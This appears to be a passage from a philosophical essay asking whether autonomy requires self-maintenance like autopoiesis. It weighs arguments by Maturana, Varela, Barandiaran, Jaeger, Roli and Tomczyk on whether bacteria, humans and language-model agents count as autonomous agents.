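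The amendment does not exclude a system merely because it was designed. If scientists built a human embryo from chemicals, the child would maintain herself like any other. But some versions reserve autonomy for living things. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) quotes the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who hold that a system with a metabolism and even minimal agency is autonomous "and therefore a biological organism".

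### Cells that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to keep going and, in doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. Reactions inside the cell make fatty molecules, which assemble into a membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself.

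A toy model shows how the loop works. Let M be the amount of membrane and E the amount of enzymes, the proteins that speed up the cell's reactions:

dM/dt = fE − bM and dE/dt = cM − rE.

Enzymes make membrane at a rate f, which depends on the food supply, and membrane breaks down at a rate b. The cell makes enzymes at a rate c for each unit of membrane, because only a membrane keeps the ingredients together, and enzymes break down at a rate r. The cell lasts only if

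fc ≥ br.

If b is 0.2 and both c and r are 0.1, f must be at least 0.2. A poison that doubles b raises this minimum to 0.4, and the cell will dissolve unless it finds more food.

Varela later generalised autopoiesis to systems that do not make their parts chemically. Roughly, a system has organisational closure if each of its processes depends on at least one other process in the system and helps sustain at least one other. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, mentions the nervous system, where nerve activity results from earlier nerve activity and produces more of it. A system with this kind of closure can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gives off waste.

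This wider notion can be too easy to satisfy. For example, two programs on a server that restart each other after a crash depend on each other to keep running, but few people would say that the pair governs itself. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) uses a stricter version, which requires a physical system to spend energy building the structures that channel its own processes, with each structure helping to produce another. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats, regulated chemistry lets them fold and assemble properly, and the resulting membrane regulates that chemistry by controlling what enters and leaves. A candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it burns up its wick and cannot make another.

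### From self-production to agency

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so its boundary is not just a line that an observer has drawn.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its interaction with its surroundings. A newborn kitten is not acting when its mother moves it closer to keep it warm, even though the move is good for it.
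- Normativity: the system regulates this interaction according to norms that come from its own need to persist. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease starts inside her body, but it is not her action, because it does not serve any such norm.

Di Paolo has also argued that autopoiesis alone is not enough. A cell might renew its membrane at a fixed rate but be unable to respond to a poison. It would produce itself but would not be adaptive, because it could not adjust its behaviour when conditions threatened it.

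Bacteria are adaptive in this sense. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often if the concentration of sugar has risen over the last few seconds, so it drifts towards the sugar. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) counts such a bacterium as an agent because it makes itself, its composition determines which chemicals nourish or poison it, and it moves accordingly.

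Defenders think this explains how a system can have goals of its own. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others bad, whatever anyone else wants. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) derive a minimal norm from this: "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". They argue that true motivation can arise only in something at risk of ceasing to exist.

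A computer program runs no such risk. As Jaeger points out, people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves, but if an online shop's agent approves £10,000 in fraudulent refunds, the shop loses the money and the agent's parameters don't change.

The difference is real, but it does not show that the bacterium has a goal. Oil is good for an engine and drought is bad for a river, yet neither has a goal. Maturana and Varela originally described living systems as purposeless and treated purposes as part of an observer's description, though Varela changed his mind late in his life.

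The bacterium's behaviour is also less closely tied to its needs than the example suggests. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its sensors respond to certain molecules, presumably because responding to them usually led its ancestors to something useful. Natural selection therefore set much of the standard by which it steers, somewhat as training sets a language model's tendencies. Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that some bacteria steer by their own energy level, and in 2010 Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo modelled a cell whose metabolism controls its swimming directly.

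The individuality condition also has a problem. The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins notes that if an observer treats the mother cat and her kitten as one system, the source of the kitten's movement lies inside that system. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw such boundaries differently depending on their research goals. But the condition was supposed to replace the observer's boundary with one the system makes for itself.

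### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail the condition of asymmetry. A model does not produce or sustain itself, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. Nothing is at stake for the model, and its goals come from outside, through the error measure its developers use in training.

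Their verdict on asymmetry is milder. They compare a bare language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes to himself. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, but if engineers give it memory, tools and a way to plan, more of what happens next depends on the model. They call language models automatic rather than autonomous, because the models can complete long operations without help but cannot define their own identity or norms.

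Barandiaran and Almendros also claim, as evidence, that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. This is their weakest point, since developers now train models to check their reasoning, and these models often correct an error before the user sees the answer. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the standard of correctness still came from training, but that objection is about who supplied the norms, and it would apply even if the model had something to lose.

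An engineer could build a language-model agent that has to act in order to persist. Suppose the shop's agent pays for its own servers out of commission on sales, and its owner deletes it if the money runs out. The agent still would not make or repair any of its parts, and failure would lead to deletion only because of the owner's rule. The owner could also restore it from a backup.

The table applies the three conditions to the four test cases, with the bacterium for comparison. The verdicts on the bacterium and the language-model agent follow Barandiaran and Almendros.

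| | Does it make and maintain itself? | Is it the source of its interactions? | Do its norms come from its need to persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Hardly: it reacts to the temperature | No: someone else sets the temperature |
| Chess program | No | Hardly: it replies to positions | No: losing costs it nothing |
| Language-model agent | No | Partly, and more so with memory and tools | No |
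| Adult human | Yes | Yes, when acting rather than being moved | Yes at the biological level; many other goals have little to do with survival |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether organisms are algorithms

Maturana and Varela called living things machines and explained them without appealing to anything outside ordinary physics. The toy cell fits this view, since its membrane and enzymes follow fixed equations. Anyone who accepts the view has replaced the mechanistic definition of autonomy with one based on organisation. Under that definition, a computer lacks autonomy because it has the wrong organisation, and a mechanism with the right organisation could be autonomous.

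Other defenders say that organisms differ from computers more deeply. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that some of what organisms do is beyond any algorithm. Their main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor's chassis, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

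1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not generally follow from another.
2. An algorithm can discover only what follows from the categories that it started with, explicitly or implicitly.
3. Organisms discover uses that lie outside any such set of categories.
4. Therefore organisms can do things that no algorithm can do.

They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might learn that the block is hard and sharp, or that it can tip over. The robot has no way to tell which discovery brings it closer to its goal, so unless its programmers have already supplied the right concepts, it can succeed only by luck. They argue that an organism does better because it has needs that make some features of the world matter to it.

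The argument's first step is plausible, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Like a robot, a crow that bends a wire into a hook doesn't have a complete list of the uses of wire. To solve a problem, a crow or a robot only has to find one use that works.

The argument also depends on what "implicitly" means. Roli and colleagues say that even a deep-learning system, whose categories nobody wrote down, is limited by its training data and learning algorithm. But a language model can produce any sequence of characters, so it could in principle describe any use a person could put into words. If its alphabet counts as a limit set in advance, so do the crow's muscles and nerve cells. Roli and colleagues need to identify a limit that applies to computers but not to brains.

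Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A reply to the LessWrong post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's trained parameters and the text of its conversation are such a history. The reply is right if "inputs" means the latest message. If the word covers everything that has ever affected the system, a mechanist will say that inputs entirely determine what a bacterium does too.

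Even if organisms are not algorithms, they could still be mechanisms, because a physical process might follow exact laws whose results no computer could calculate. This possibility can be easy to miss in Jaeger's writing, because he uses "machine" only for a mechanism on which an outside agent has imposed a purpose. By that definition, a wild bacterium is not a machine, even if the laws of chemistry account for everything it does.

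Jaeger accepts that organisms never break the laws of physics, but says that those laws do not fully determine the direction in which an organism builds itself. This claim could mean that the laws are not enough without a description of the organism's present state. Similarly, an astronomer cannot use the law of gravitation to predict where the Moon will be tomorrow without knowing its position and speed today. On this reading, Jaeger's claim is compatible with mechanism. The claim could also mean that the laws and the complete physical state together fail to account for what an organism does, even allowing for chance. In that case, he rejects the premise that humans are mechanisms, and he needs evidence that biologists have not found.

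Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish simulating a process from carrying it out. A computer can simulate digestion without digesting anything, and a program that simulates a starving cell isn't starving. This distinction supports the view that present programs don't maintain themselves, without assuming that organisms are exempt from physical law.

### Survival and other goals

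The amended definition counts a bacterium as autonomous but not a language-model agent that manages a shop's accounts for a week. Many defenders accept this because they regard the bacterium's autonomy as a minimal kind that more complex kinds build on. But people who ask whether an AI system is autonomous usually mean something closer to human autonomy, and being alive does not explain how humans get from the minimal kind to their own.

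Self-maintenance does not seem to be enough for choosing goals. No person gave a bacterium the goal of survival, but the bacterium did not choose that goal either, and it cannot consider giving it up. In this respect it resembles the imaginary machine that can only ever make paper clips.

People sometimes reject survival as a goal. Jaeger writes in a footnote that most self-sacrifice by organisms benefits their relatives or other members of their species, and that suicide is a curious case in which a person overcomes a deep instinct with considerable effort. A hunger striker who dies for a political cause does not follow a norm of self-preservation, yet many people would say she governs herself to an unusual degree.

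Barandiaran and Almendros answer that humans have more than a biological identity to maintain, because a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another. One of their examples is a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper because philosophy is part of who he is. His norms come from preserving that identity as well as from staying alive. This could explain the hunger striker, who may be preserving her political identity even though doing so harms her body.

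But software might have habits of this kind too. Suppose the shop's agent keeps a file of notes about its preferred ways of working. It reads the notes before each task and updates them afterwards, and any note unused for a month is deleted. A habit of checking receipts carefully would then last only if the agent kept practising it, and the note and the practice would sustain each other. A defender could object that the developers set up the file and the deletion rule, but people don't choose how their own memory works either. A better objection is that a few notes are far simpler than a human character, though the difference is one of degree.

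It is also not obvious that an agent needs to be at risk. It seems that a woman whose body could no longer age, starve or suffer injury could still decide to learn the violin and later give it up for chess. Defenders of the risk requirement can reply that her skills would fade without practice, so part of her identity would still be precarious. But that reply relies on the upkeep of habits, which does not require a living body.

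### Artificial self-maintaining systems

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. Particles moved around a grid, and a catalyst turned pairs of them into links. The links joined into a chain around the catalyst, and when a link decayed, a new one could fill the gap. Jaeger agrees that programs can imitate autopoiesis to some extent, but he thinks no simulation can capture everything an organism might do. The simulated chain also did not maintain the computer it ran on.

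More elaborate digital creatures, in programs such as Tierra and Avida, compete, reproduce and evolve. Avida's creatures process "nutrients" for the energy they need to survive, and some have evolved into parasites. Roli and colleagues deny that this processing of nutrients is a real metabolism. They add that the creatures can exploit a new food source only if the programmers have already made it a possible food.

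Chemists have come closer with real materials. In 1994 Peter Walde, Pier Luigi Luisi and colleagues reported experiments with tiny bubbles whose membranes were made of a fatty acid. They added an oily compound that broke down at the membranes into more of the fatty acid, which formed more bubbles. In 2001 Luisi's group added a reaction that destroyed the fatty acid, and found that the amount of membrane stayed roughly constant when the two reactions balanced. The bubbles produced their own boundaries, but they were not adaptive, because the chemists had to supply the ingredients and the bubbles could not seek out more when supplies ran low.

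Another approach starts with living material. In 2020 Sam Kriegman and colleagues used a computer program to design small moving bodies and built them from frog cells. The bodies could close up after a cut. Roli and colleagues mention this kind of biological robotics as an obvious way round the limits they see in algorithms, so their argument applies to computers as people now build them, not to everything artificial. Jaeger likewise expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

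Tomczyk argues that an autonomous system need not be alive. She applies the three conditions to a person using a device such as a smartphone to solve a problem, and concludes that the person and the device can form a single agent, although only the person is alive. She reaches a similar conclusion about some groups, which maintain themselves partly through language. One objection is that groups do not produce their own members, and members can leave. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as a group's components, with each act leading to more communication.

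Tomczyk suggests that if anyone ever creates an autonomous artificial system, it will be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism without being biologically alive. In her conclusion, she claims only that such a system is likely to have the functional characteristics of an organism. Her two examples give this limited support because, as she acknowledges, living people do the self-maintaining in both. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment.

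If someone built such a system, a defender of the amendment would struggle to exclude it just because it was not made of cells. Jaeger himself holds that living things differ from non-living things in their organisation rather than their material. A robot that gathered its own energy, made its own parts and built its own controls could therefore be as autonomous, in his sense, as a bacterium.
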